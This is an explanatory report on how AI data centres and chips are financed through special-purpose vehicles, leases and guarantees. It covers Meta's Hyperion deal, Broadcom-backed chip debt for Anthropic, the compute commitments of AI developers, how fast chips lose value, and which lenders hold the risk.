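The guarantee also affects whether the company reports a finance lease or an operating lease. An operating lease is more like ordinary rent, and companies usually leave it out of the debt they report. Accountants commonly treat a lease as a finance lease if the present value of the rent and the guaranteed amount together reaches about 90% of the asset's value. Suppose the tenant of the $10 billion site signs for four years and guarantees that the site will be worth at least $8 billion at the end. The rent has a present value of $3.5 billion and the guarantee has a present value of $6.3 billion. Together they equal 98% of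 the site's value, so this is a finance lease. If the tenant instead caps its guarantee at $2 billion of losses, the total falls to about half of the site's value. A cap therefore limits the company's losses and can also help it qualify for an operating lease.

A guarantor that isn't the tenant, such as a chip maker, follows different rules. The guarantor records an estimate of what its promise is worth, which may be small, and discloses the most it could have to pay in the notes to its accounts. That maximum ignores anything the guarantor might recover by selling the collateral, according to capefearadvisors.

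A lease's start date can keep even more off the balance sheet than its length can, because a tenant records no lease liability before the lease begins. Anthropic's October 2026 filing, made before its planned share sale, shows an extreme case. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By 30 June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. These leases begin between 2026 and 2028. The filing discloses them, but the 30 June balance sheet does not include them as liabilities.

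The Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes. This includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as debt. Not all of it is hidden debt, since a company that has promised to buy chips will receive chips in return, and it may never have to pay on a guarantee. But a lender who looks only at a hyperscaler's bonds will miss much of this exposure.

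### Meta's data centre in Louisiana

In October 2025 Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, to develop and own its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. The funds own 80%. Meta owns the other 20% and manages the construction and the property. Bisnow's *Meta Pushes Its Largest Data Center Project Off Its Books* calls the deal a turning point in how large technology companies use special-purpose vehicles (SPVs).

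Press reports give different figures for the size of the deal. Meta was seeking $26 billion of debt for the project in September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025) puts the development cost at about $27 billion and the size of the "private capital deal" at $30 billion.

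The $27 billion covers the buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and connectivity, but not the servers. The two owners agreed to fund it in proportion to their shares, so Blue Owl's funds owe about $21.6 billion and Meta about $5.4 billion.

Even $26 billion of debt is more than Blue Owl's share of the cost, probably because the debt also covers interest. A campus under construction earns no rent, so its owners have to raise enough money to pay lenders until the tenant moves in. At 6% a year, four years of interest on $26 billion comes to more than $6 billion. Equity from Blue Owl's side would raise the total further, so a $30 billion financing is consistent with a campus that costs $27 billion.

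Meta agreed to rent the whole campus once it is complete, for a first term of only four years with options to extend. Lenders would normally hesitate to finance buildings that take decades to pay off when the tenant has committed to only four years' rent, so Meta added a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than the guaranteed amount, Meta pays the joint venture, up to a cap. Bloomberg reports that the guarantee "made all the difference" and set off a bidding war among lenders.

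#### How the deal fares under the accounting tests

Control is the most debatable of the three judgements. Meta runs the construction and the property, and its guarantee exposes it to losses, so it comes close to meeting both conditions for consolidation. But the decisions that matter most are arguably those about financing the campus and about re-letting or selling it if Meta leaves. If the contracts give those decisions to Blue Owl's funds, Meta can keep the joint venture out of its accounts even though it manages the site from day to day.

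The other two judgements fit together less comfortably. Meta can count only four years of rent if it isn't reasonably certain to stay, and it can leave out the guarantee if it probably won't have to pay for leaving. Both can be true at once. Suppose a tenant has a 60% chance of renewing its lease. That is probably too low to be "reasonably certain", so the tenant counts only the first four years. Suppose also that if it leaves, there is an even chance that the site will be worth less than the guaranteed sum. The chance of paying is then

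0.4 × 0.5 = 20%,

which is far from "probable", so the guarantee adds nothing to the lease liability either.

Rent protects the lenders if the tenant stays, and the guarantee protects them, up to its cap, if the tenant leaves. The accounting rules treat staying and leaving as separate uncertain events, neither likely enough to count in full, even though the tenant is certain to do one or the other. This is a good reason to regard the deal as closer to borrowing than it appears on the balance sheet, even if Meta has applied every rule correctly.

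### The vehicle that bought Anthropic's chips

In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $35 billion to buy chips for Anthropic. Apollo described the deal as the largest private financing ever. The chips are TPUs, Google's AI processors, which Broadcom helps to design. According to Quartz (2026), an Apollo unit called Atlas SP Partners set up the SPV, which buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic.

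The reported sums differ slightly here too. The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026) gives $36 billion as the amount the two firms were seeking in late May. The research group Epoch AI counts $34.5 billion of debt in the final deal, and capefearadvisors cites reports of about $800 million of equity. Together these come to about $35.3 billion, close to the announced $35 billion.

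The debt has three layers, or tranches, whose terms Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) sets out:

| Layer | Amount | Yearly return | Does Broadcom support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 notes | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Equity | about $0.8 billion | whatever is left | No |

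If the money runs short, the SPV repays the A1 and A2 notes before the B notes and pays the shareholders last. The B notes and the equity make up about 15% of the total, so they can absorb a loss of that size before the A notes depend on any support from Broadcom. The equity alone can absorb only about 2%.

Anthropic leases the chips for five years, and its payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. The proceeds go to the investors, and Broadcom covers any shortfall on the A notes. Suppose the SPV owes $20 billion on the A notes and $3 billion on the B notes, and the equipment sells for $12 billion. The holders of the A notes get the $12 billion plus $8 billion from Broadcom, and the holders of the B notes get nothing.

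Quartz reports that Broadcom must cover the full balance of the A notes, which total $30 billion, while Broadcom's quarterly report puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion. Both can be right, because the balance may never reach $30 billion. Epoch AI expects lenders to pay out the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Anthropic starts paying before the last stage. If the balance did reach $30 billion, the guarantee would fall $1 billion short in the worst case.

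The interest rates give some idea of what Broadcom's promise is worth. Investors wanted 8.5% on the B notes and 5.75% on the A2 notes, a gap of 2.75 percentage points. On $24 billion, that is $660 million a year. Broadcom supports the A2 notes, but the SPV also repays them first, which makes them safer still, so Epoch AI rightly treats the gap as an upper limit on the value of the promise.

#### Where the debt appears

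The loan is not on Anthropic's balance sheet, as The Next Web observes, but Anthropic has to record the leases as the equipment comes into use. The leases last five years, which is most of the time such chips are expected to be kept. If the rent is to repay nearly all of the debt in that time, its present value has to be close to the amount the SPV borrowed. Once all the chips are running, Anthropic should therefore report a liability of roughly the same size as the loan, minus what it has already paid.

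Meta's deal is different because a four-year lease covers only a small part of a building's life. The structure can keep much of the debt out of Meta's accounts for years. Anthropic mainly gains access to money. When it announced in November 2025 that it planned to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Its record was too short for many lenders to trust it with that much, but they were willing to lend with Broadcom backing most of the debt.

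Broadcom takes on the risk to sell more chips. Campbell and Pau, reporters at the technology news site The Information, call this a risky way to boost demand and note that Nvidia, which has used similar methods, has more money. Broadcom said in an April filing that Anthropic's use of the capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success".

#### The buildings for the chips

A second set of vehicles pays for the data centres where the chips run. Epoch AI counts five projects with about $15.2 billion of debt, which brings the total for chips and buildings to almost $50 billion. In each project, a separate company borrows, builds a data centre and rents it to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which supplies it to Anthropic. Google promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

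At one of these sites, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf raised $3.2 billion at 7.75%. Fluidstack's lease runs for ten years, with two five-year extension options. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return. But Google's support for each lease starts only when that lease begins, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. Epoch AI thinks the risk of delay and the limits on Google's support help explain the fairly high interest rate.

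The chip and building loans have different guarantors but depend largely on the same source of income. If Anthropic ran out of money, it would stop paying for the chips, and Fluidstack would lose the customer whose payments support its rent. Lenders could then ask Broadcom and Google to pay at about the same time. Google also sells the chips and, according to capefearadvisors, owns roughly 14% of Anthropic, so it would lose money in several ways.

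### A hypothetical tenant leaves in year four

The hypothetical $10 billion site shows what a guarantee does when a deal goes wrong. By the end of the fourth year, the SPV has paid its debt down from $9 billion to $8 billion. The tenant then leaves, and the empty site sells for $5 billion. The owners lose their $1 billion of equity, and the lenders are still owed $3 billion.

With a full guarantee, the guarantor pays the missing $3 billion and the lenders lose nothing. If the guarantee has a cap of $2 billion, the guarantor pays $2 billion and the lenders lose the remaining $1 billion. In general, the guarantor pays whichever is smaller, the cap or the shortfall:

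| Sale price | Shortfall | Full guarantee: guarantor pays | Capped guarantee: guarantor pays | Capped guarantee: lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 billion | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| $6 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | nothing |
| $5 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| $3 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |

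A full guarantee makes the loan about as safe as the guarantor. Lenders have little reason to study the site, because they lose money only if the site doesn't cover the debt and the guarantor can't pay. If the guarantee is capped, lenders are protected from moderate losses but bear extreme ones, so they need to know what an empty data centre would sell for.

If the tenant is the guarantor, the guarantee also makes its option to leave less valuable. A tenant that no longer needs the site could save $1 billion a year by leaving at the end of the lease, but with a full guarantee, leaving would cost it $3 billion at once, as much as three more years of rent. The tenant might therefore keep paying for a site it barely uses, which is good for the lenders.

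### Who carries the risk?

The case for these structures is that they pass risk to investors who want it and can judge it. Buyers of the B notes accepted the risk of losing money on Anthropic and its chips in return for 8.5% a year. Insurers and pension funds have obligations lasting decades, so long leases can suit them better than they suit a technology company. There may also be too little money elsewhere. Insurance Journal (2026) cites JPMorgan's view that hyperscalers will need every part of the capital markets to build all the capacity.

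Keeping one project in one SPV also makes it easier to see what a loan depends on. The lenders have a claim on particular buildings, chips and contracts, and don't have to compete for these with the technology company's other creditors. Those creditors benefit too, because a failed project can cost the company no more than its stake, its remaining rent and its guarantees. Developers contribute sites with electricity and permits, which the technology company would need years to obtain itself.

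The technology company also keeps some flexibility. Nobody knows how much computing Meta will need in 2035, or where. Meta can leave Hyperion if its plans change, while an owner would have to find a buyer. Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s $27B Hyperion Campus* adds that the joint venture lets Meta spread out its capital spending and manage risk while keeping control of construction.

These benefits are smallest in a downturn. A hyperscaler is most likely to abandon a data centre when demand for AI computing is weak. Other companies would then be giving up space too, so an empty site would sell for little and the hyperscaler would owe a lot under its guarantee. The risk it had passed to outside investors would return to it when its cloud business was probably earning less.

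Eren, Krohn and Todorov mention three ways trouble could spread through these vehicles, including guarantees coming due and problems with refinancing. If the SPV can't replace a maturing loan and the lenders seize the site, the tenant could lose the building that houses its servers, even if it has paid every bill and given no guarantee. To prevent this, the tenant might lend the SPV the money itself, although no contract requires it to. Banks made this kind of choice in 2007, when Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from its off-balance-sheet investment vehicles onto its own books.

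The third is a cut in lending by private credit funds, which tend to lend freely in good times and pull back in bad ones. A company that depends on new SPVs for its next data centres would then have to stop building or borrow in its own name. It would probably pay a higher spread by that point, because bond investors would share the funds' worries.

How much of the risk returns to the company depends on the contracts. In the hypothetical case, a full guarantee leaves the guarantor with the whole $3 billion loss, apart from the share absorbed by equity. A capped guarantee leaves part of the loss with the lenders, and the holders of Anthropic's B notes have no guarantee from Broadcom. The structures can therefore transfer some risk to lenders as well as hide debt, but a company can still be liable for what an SPV owes.

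A guarantee depends on the guarantor's strength as much as on its wording. Meta earns large profits from advertising, so a payment on one campus would hurt the company without threatening it. Any hyperscaler would find it harder to meet guarantees on many sites in the same year, and a chip supplier whose sales were falling for the same reason would find it harder still. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone plan to use their platform for more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2028, and the $35 billion deal covers only a little over one gigawatt. If Broadcom supported the rest on similar terms, and its exposure grew in proportion, its guarantees would exceed $500 billion before any repayments.

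## Can rents and resale values cover the loans?

A data-centre lender is repaid from the tenant's payments or, if those stop, from selling the asset. Anthropic looks able to make its payments for the next year or two, while OpenAI still needs new money from investors to make its own. Selling the asset protects the lender poorly if it is mostly chips, because nobody knows how fast chips will lose value, and they would probably lose it fastest when tenants were failing.

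### Revenue against commitments

Much of the rent for new AI computing comes, directly or through a cloud company, from two tenants. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed contracts for computing power at face value, including deals that only set a maximum. The two developers' latest results look like this beside their contracts:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
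|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Signed computing contracts | $671.5 billion | $730.4 billion |

The two companies have historically counted revenue differently, so their figures aren't strictly comparable (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

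#### Anthropic

Anthropic's own total is higher than the tracker's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's 2 November filing disclosed about $895.4 billion of future spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. Anthropic has therefore promised to spend about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace of about $68 billion a year.

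That ratio says little about whether Anthropic can pay, because the commitments run until 2045. The dates in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) are more useful. If the amount due by the end of 2030 includes the first year's, the bill is spread like this:

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
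| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The first year's bill is slightly more than Anthropic now earns in a year, before it pays any staff. But according to Nolan, the company had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its share sale, priced at $83 a share on 18 November, brings in about $79 billion more before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Together these could cover the commitments until early 2029 with no revenue, if the company had no other costs.

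The commitments will be harder to meet from late 2027 to 2030. If Anthropic can spend 70 cents of each dollar of revenue on them, it would need about $167 billion of revenue a year to pay $117 billion, which is two and a half times its current pace. Three more quarters of 47% growth would be more than enough, but growth is slowing quickly, down from 144% in the second quarter. Anthropic would also have to keep its revenue at that level for years.

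Anthropic's third-quarter loss is less worrying than it looks. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) quotes the company attributing the loss to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and high prices, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

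EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the filings also include an estimated $150–175 billion of computing payments outside the stated total. According to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026), $42 billion of Broadcom notes pay for Anthropic's chip rent, and the 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. A dollar of rent paid this way becomes a debt of $1.54 after five years. Because this rent is paid with borrowed money, lenders can learn little from on-time payments about whether Anthropic's customers are paying enough.

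The firmness of the commitments matters as much as their size. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable. These include minimum-spend deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, under which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave any of those three deals if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a contract worth $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX until May 2029, but either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice. A lender to SpaceX can therefore count on only about three months of that income, or $3.75 billion.

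Firm contracts protect the suppliers and their lenders at Anthropic's expense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company orders capacity for a growth scenario near the 10th percentile. If that estimate is right, growth still has roughly a one in ten chance of falling short of the plan.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the company lost $10.9 billion from operations in the third quarter. It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

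OpenAI expects this to continue for years. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a July company presentation obtained by the Financial Times. The presentation projected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, and computing and infrastructure costs of about $856 billion over the five years. If revenue grew at a steady rate, about 77% a year, it would total roughly $760 billion over the period. OpenAI could therefore meet its own very ambitious sales forecast and still take in less than its computing cost. The presentation projected free cash flow of −$278 billion for the period, a shortfall that investors, lenders or suppliers would have to fund.

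The contracts OpenAI has already disclosed total less than that plan. An analyst at the research firm Bernstein estimates that they will cost $614 billion by 2030, with yearly spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031, according to *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026). The estimate assumes that every project opens on schedule. OpenAI pays as capacity comes into use, so a delay would lower its bill but hurt the lenders who financed the site.

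Shares of several suppliers fell in October on news that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, not the $70 billion that had been circulating. Landymore treats the gap as a shortfall. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) attributes it to investors scaling up OpenAI's figure to compare it with Anthropic's, which, unlike OpenAI's, includes sales through cloud partners. This explanation is more convincing because OpenAI's revenue had just grown by nearly half in one quarter. Still, CoreWeave, a large neocloud, fell 8% that day, and Oracle fell 6%.

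#### The neoclouds

CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI is worth up to $22.4 billion, but Bernstein stresses that this is a maximum, not guaranteed income. The sum is only about 3% of OpenAI's signed contracts, so OpenAI could cut back there with little effect on its own plans. CoreWeave would then have to find new customers to rent chips it had bought with borrowed money, which is a risk for its lenders.

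The Information quotes a CoreWeave executive, Nick Robbins, as saying earlier in 2026 that the company couldn't raise cash fast enough to keep up with demand and that "there's always gonna be a timing mismatch". A neocloud loses some sales to this mismatch while demand exceeds supply. If supply ever exceeds demand, it will have idle chips and loan payments to make. Bernstein also thinks neoclouds are the suppliers most at risk once the computing shortage eases, and sees little near-term danger in these contracts for the big cloud companies.

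Some neoclouds have barely begun to earn the income they are due under their contracts. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Nscale, a British neocloud, holds a commitment from an AI developer equal to 3,133 times its revenue for a year, compared with a multiple of 9.9 for Oracle. Spread over 15 years, Nscale's commitment would still bring in about 200 times that year's revenue annually. The main risk in lending to Nscale is therefore that it won't manage to build the sites, and the tenant's ability to pay matters only once they are built.

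### What could a lender sell?

If the tenant stops paying and no guarantor makes up the difference, the lender has to sell the site. What it gets depends on how much of the money went into things that last. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a campus for training AI models, with 200 megawatts of power, costs about $8.2 billion:

| Part of the site | Cost | Useful life | Main threat to the resale value |
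|---|---|---|---|
| Land | not listed separately | unlimited | few other uses in a remote place |
| Building and cooling | $2.2 billion | decades | new chips may need a different design |
| Power connection | $0.4 billion | decades | plentiful electricity elsewhere |
| Chips and other computing equipment | $5.6 billion | about 3 to 6 years, disputed | newer chips and falling rents |

About two-thirds of the spending goes to the part that ages fastest. The power connection is the cheapest item on the list, but it may hold its value best because a new one can take several years to obtain. A buyer might want an empty site mainly for that connection.

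Buildings can also become outdated. A rack of ordinary servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts and could be cooled with air, while a modern AI rack draws 80 to 120 kilowatts or more and needs liquid cooling. Many older data centres are therefore unsuitable for the newest chips, and today's may become unsuitable too if the next generation needs a different design. Training campuses can also be far from cities, where they have access to cheap power but are less attractive to tenants who need to be close to their users for fast responses.

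Van Nieuwerburgh thinks lenders typically finance 70–80% of the cost of buildings and power equipment, while hyperscalers pay for much of the computing equipment themselves. On this campus, a 75% loan against the building and power connection would be $1.95 billion, and the lender would be covered until they lost a quarter of their value. This is ordinary property lending, but loans against chips are newer. Van Nieuwerburgh compares them with aircraft loans, which also rely on leases and resale. But aircraft last longer than chips and are less exposed to sudden advances in technology.

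### How fast do chips age?

Judge says in *Brian Judge homes in on the growing mismatch* that chips are "effectively unusable" after three to five years, but offers no data. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagrees. In a statement quoted in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments*, he says that Nvidia keeps improving its chips through software, which extends their "useful life" and improves their "economics over time". Huang was promoting a plan for six investment firms to lend up to $500 billion to Nvidia's customers. In March 2025, when Nvidia had a new generation of chips to sell, he had joked that nobody would take the previous one even for free.

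Most used chips are sold privately, so rents are easier to track than resale prices. In June 2025 Amazon cut the list price for renting Nvidia's H100 chips by 44%, a little under two years after it began offering them, which works out to a fall of about 25% a year. But in November 2025 CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that when the contract on a batch of H100s ended, the company immediately rented them to a new customer at 95% of the original price. He also said that its A100 chips, a 2020 design, were fully booked. CoreWeave has an interest in saying so, but the claims are consistent with a chip shortage.

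The shortage continued into 2026. Anthropic told investors that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. Owners of chips that are available now can therefore charge a premium. This probably supports the value of older chips too, but that value may fall, because suppliers are agreeing to lower prices for later years than they can get now.

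Companies' accounts are also inconclusive about how long servers last. From January 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry, who bet against US mortgages before 2008, estimated in November 2025 that such long lives would lead the big cloud companies to understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

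The assumed life of the chips has a large effect on reported profits. A company that buys $1 billion of chips deducts $333 million a year if it assumes they last three years, and $167 million if it assumes six. But the assumption doesn't change the rent the chips earn or the price a lender could sell them for. A company that writes off its chips too slowly therefore looks like a safer borrower than it is.

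Much of the dispute depends on whether chips or electricity will be scarcer. An old chip that still works is worth keeping as long as its rent exceeds its running costs, and a shortage of chips keeps rents up. If electricity is the limit, each old chip takes up power that a newer one could use to do more work, so an operator may replace it while it is still profitable. Van Nieuwerburgh considers power the tightest constraint for large training sites, which suggests chips will have shorter lives there. Operators could still move old chips to less demanding work in places with spare power.

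Resale values can also fall faster than rents, because a buyer pays for the margin a chip earns after operating costs. If a chip rents for $3 an hour and costs $1 an hour to power, cool and house, the owner's margin is $2. If the rent then falls by 40%, to $1.80, the margin falls by 60%, to 80 cents.

### A hypothetical loan against chips

Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of chips and borrows $800 million against them. It repays $160 million a year for five years, plus interest. The chips lose either 20% or 40% of their remaining value each year:

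| After year | Still owed | Chips' value, falling 20% a year | Chips' value, falling 40% a year | Surplus or shortfall at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $800 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | +$200 million |
| 1 | $640 million | $800 million | $600 million | −$40 million |
| 2 | $480 million | $640 million | $360 million | −$120 million |
| 3 | $320 million | $512 million | $216 million | −$104 million |
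| 4 | $160 million | $410 million | $130 million | −$30 million |
| 5 | nothing | $328 million | $78 million | +$78 million |

If the chips lose 20% of their value a year, they always cover the loan, but if they lose 40% a year, they don't cover it at the end of any of the first four years. They can lose up to about 31% a year and still cover the loan, because they must be worth at least 48% of their original value after two years, and 0.69 × 0.69 ≈ 0.48. Amazon's H100 rental prices fell a little more slowly than that, but resale values may fall faster than rents.

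A shortfall costs the lender nothing while the neocloud keeps paying. But defaults and low resale prices tend to come together, for both chips and empty data centres. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a slump in which chips lose 40% of their value a year and the neocloud fails after two years, and a 90% chance that chips lose 20% a year and the neocloud pays in full. The average fall is 22% a year, and at that rate the chips would always cover the loan. However, the lender has to sell the chips only in the slump, when it loses $120 million before the costs of the sale.

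A shorter loan would solve this problem. If the neocloud repaid the $800 million over three years, it would owe $533 million after the first year and $267 million after the second, less than the chips would be worth even at the 40% rate. But it would have to repay $267 million a year instead of $160 million, so it would need higher rents or a smaller loan. A loan with no principal due until the end of the fifth year would be far riskier. Even at the 20% rate, the neocloud would then owe $800 million against chips worth $328 million, and it would need a new loan that the chips were no longer valuable enough to secure.

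### Useful technology and unpaid lenders

Lenders could lose money even if AI satisfies its users. Judge points out that AI's revenues are uncertain while repayment dates are fixed, and that a data centre can be heavily used without earning its owner enough to pay the debt. This happened to many lenders who financed railways and telecoms networks.

Suppose a data centre earns $300 million a year, costs $80 million to run and owes its lenders $200 million a year, leaving $20 million to spare. If competition lowers rents by 20%, it earns $240 million and falls $40 million short, even with every chip in use. Its tenants benefit, and perhaps their customers do too, but the lenders have no claim on those gains.

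Competition is already lowering the prices AI developers charge. Nolan reports that price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose because customers used much more, and the build-out relies on usage growth continuing to outweigh price cuts. If a developer halves its price and customers use 80% more, its revenue falls by a tenth, and it may need more computing to serve them.

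The required growth is large. Judge cites an estimate by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia that the hyperscalers' roughly $750 billion of AI capex in 2026 must generate about $1.5 trillion from end customers over the equipment's life. Over five years that would be $300 billion a year, while OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter pace. Other companies sell AI services too, so the gap is smaller than these figures suggest. But Cahn's figure covers only one year's spending, and equipment bought the next year will also have to generate revenue.

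If the owner of the data centre in the example defaulted, a buyer might get it for half of what it cost to build. The buyer would have half as much to pay back, so it could make a profit at rents too low to cover the first owner's loans. The tenants might notice no change except a new landlord.

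## Who holds the debt, and how much of it can regulators see?

Anyone with a pension, a life insurance policy or a broad bond fund probably lends a little to the AI build-out. Regulators can count most of the publicly sold bonds, but they know much less about private loans and often can't tell who would lose money if the borrower defaulted.

The best public figures come from the Federal Reserve, BIS staff and the European Central Bank (ECB). Most of them measure what borrowers owe, not what each kind of investor owns:

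| Holder | Best figure | Date | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond funds, insurers, pension funds and other buyers of public debt | over $1.1 trillion tied to advanced computing | autumn 2026 | how much each group holds, and most private loans |
| Private credit funds, lending to AI-related companies | over $200 billion | January 2026 | data-centre owners that count as property companies |
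| Private credit funds, lending to software companies that AI may displace | over $500 billion | end of 2025 | software makers that don't sell by subscription |
| Euro area banks | exposure not "material", with no sum given | November 2026 | losses that reach banks through other lenders |

### Bond funds, insurers and pension funds

Many bond funds track an index, so they hold each company's bonds roughly in proportion to the amount outstanding. Advanced computing now accounts for about 31% of new investment-grade bonds from nonfinancial companies. If AI debt started at 5% of an index, and each year 15% of the bonds matured and were replaced by new ones with that 31% share, AI debt would reach 9% of the index after one year and 15% after three. Funds tracking the index would then hold more AI debt without any manager having decided to buy more.

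Bonds are the easiest part of the debt to trace, because US mutual funds publish their holdings and US insurers list the bonds they own in filings to state regulators. Deciding which bonds count as AI debt is harder. Amazon, for example, borrows for warehouses as well as data centres, and its bondholders have a claim on the whole company.

Insurers and pension funds also buy debt that never reaches the public market. According to the BIS box of March 2026, private credit funds and other institutional investors hold the debt of the SPVs that own data centres. *Financing the AI boom*, an October article in International Banker (not the BIS bulletin of the same name), reports that Blue Owl placed some of the debt for Meta's Hyperion campus with PIMCO and other selected bond investors. PIMCO mostly invests other people's money, so knowing that it bought the debt doesn't show whose savings would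 bear a loss.

Slok (2026), Apollo's chief economist, argues in a paper for the ECB's annual forum that such investors make this boom more stable than booms that relied on bank credit. A pension fund whose obligations fall due in 20 years can wait for a data centre with a 20-year life to pay off, while bank depositors can withdraw their money overnight. Slok also cites research that found insurers to be "safe hands" that steady prices in a downturn.

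This is a good argument about forced sales, but a patient lender can still lose money. If a pension fund lends $100 million against a site that ends up worth $60 million, and nobody makes up the difference, it loses $40 million however long it waits. The 20-year life applies only to the building, and the chips inside age much faster. Apollo also has a stake in the argument because it arranges loans like the $35 billion one for Anthropic's chips and owns a life insurer.

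### Private lenders and software companies

Private credit funds have lent far more to software companies than to the AI-related companies in Bulletin 120. The BIS's *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026) puts the funds' loans to software-as-a-service firms, which rent out software by subscription, at over $500 billion at the end of 2025, up from almost $8 billion in 2015. The 2025 total was 19% of all direct loans.

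Lenders liked these companies for their steady subscriptions, high margins and low need for equipment. *Financing the digital economy* (Doerr, 2026) describes private credit as lending against cash flows and intangible assets, which for a software firm include code and customer contracts. If the firm's customers leave, the lender has little physical property to sell to recover the loan.

*AI disruption in private credit* (Avalos, Cornelli and Eren, 2026), published on 14 July 2026 as Bulletin 128, examines business development companies (BDCs), US funds that typically lend to small and mid-sized firms. Outsiders can see this part of the lending best because BDCs must report every loan to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) each quarter. About 170 BDCs hold some $550 billion in assets and originate about a fifth of all US direct loans.

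These funds have lent around $115 billion to software firms, about a fifth of all their lending. Roughly three-quarters of that went to makers of productivity, application and automation tools, the products AI can most directly replace. Other software firms may keep their customers by adding AI to their products, but at thinner margins, because AI also makes it cheaper for competitors to enter the market.

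The size of the exposure depends on what counts as software. Alternative Credit Investor's *PIK usage in BDCs remains “broadly stable” despite software concerns* (2026) reports that S&P puts "software and related sectors" at roughly 29% of BDC assets. On $550 billion of assets, that would be about $160 billion.

#### Two ways to lose

A private lender can lose money if AI disappoints, because AI companies may fail to repay, and also if AI succeeds, because it may ruin the lender's software borrowers. Suppose a fund has lent $1 billion in roughly average proportions, including $80 million to AI-related companies and $190 million to software companies. If it loses a quarter of what it lent to any group that gets into trouble, it would lose $20 million if the AI-related companies did and $47.5 million if the software companies did.

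| What happens | Loss on AI loans | Loss on software loans | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | $20 million | none | $20 million |
| AI succeeds and replaces much software | none | $47.5 million | $47.5 million |
| AI replaces software, but competition keeps AI companies' income low | $20 million | $47.5 million | $67.5 million |

Owning both kinds of company would hedge a shareholder's risk, since large gains on one could offset losses on the other, but a lender does not share in such gains.

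The last row is the worst for the fund, and it is plausible. ECB president Lagarde (2026) named price competition from a cheaper open-source model as one way AI companies' revenue could fall short. A cheap model would also make it easier for customers to do without their old software.

#### Have lenders charged for the risk?

Avalos and colleagues found that by late 2025 BDCs charged software companies, other technology companies and all other borrowers broadly similar spreads. Spreads had fallen for all three groups, most steeply on new loans. Less than 1% of software loans were behind on payments, a smaller share than in the rest of the portfolios.

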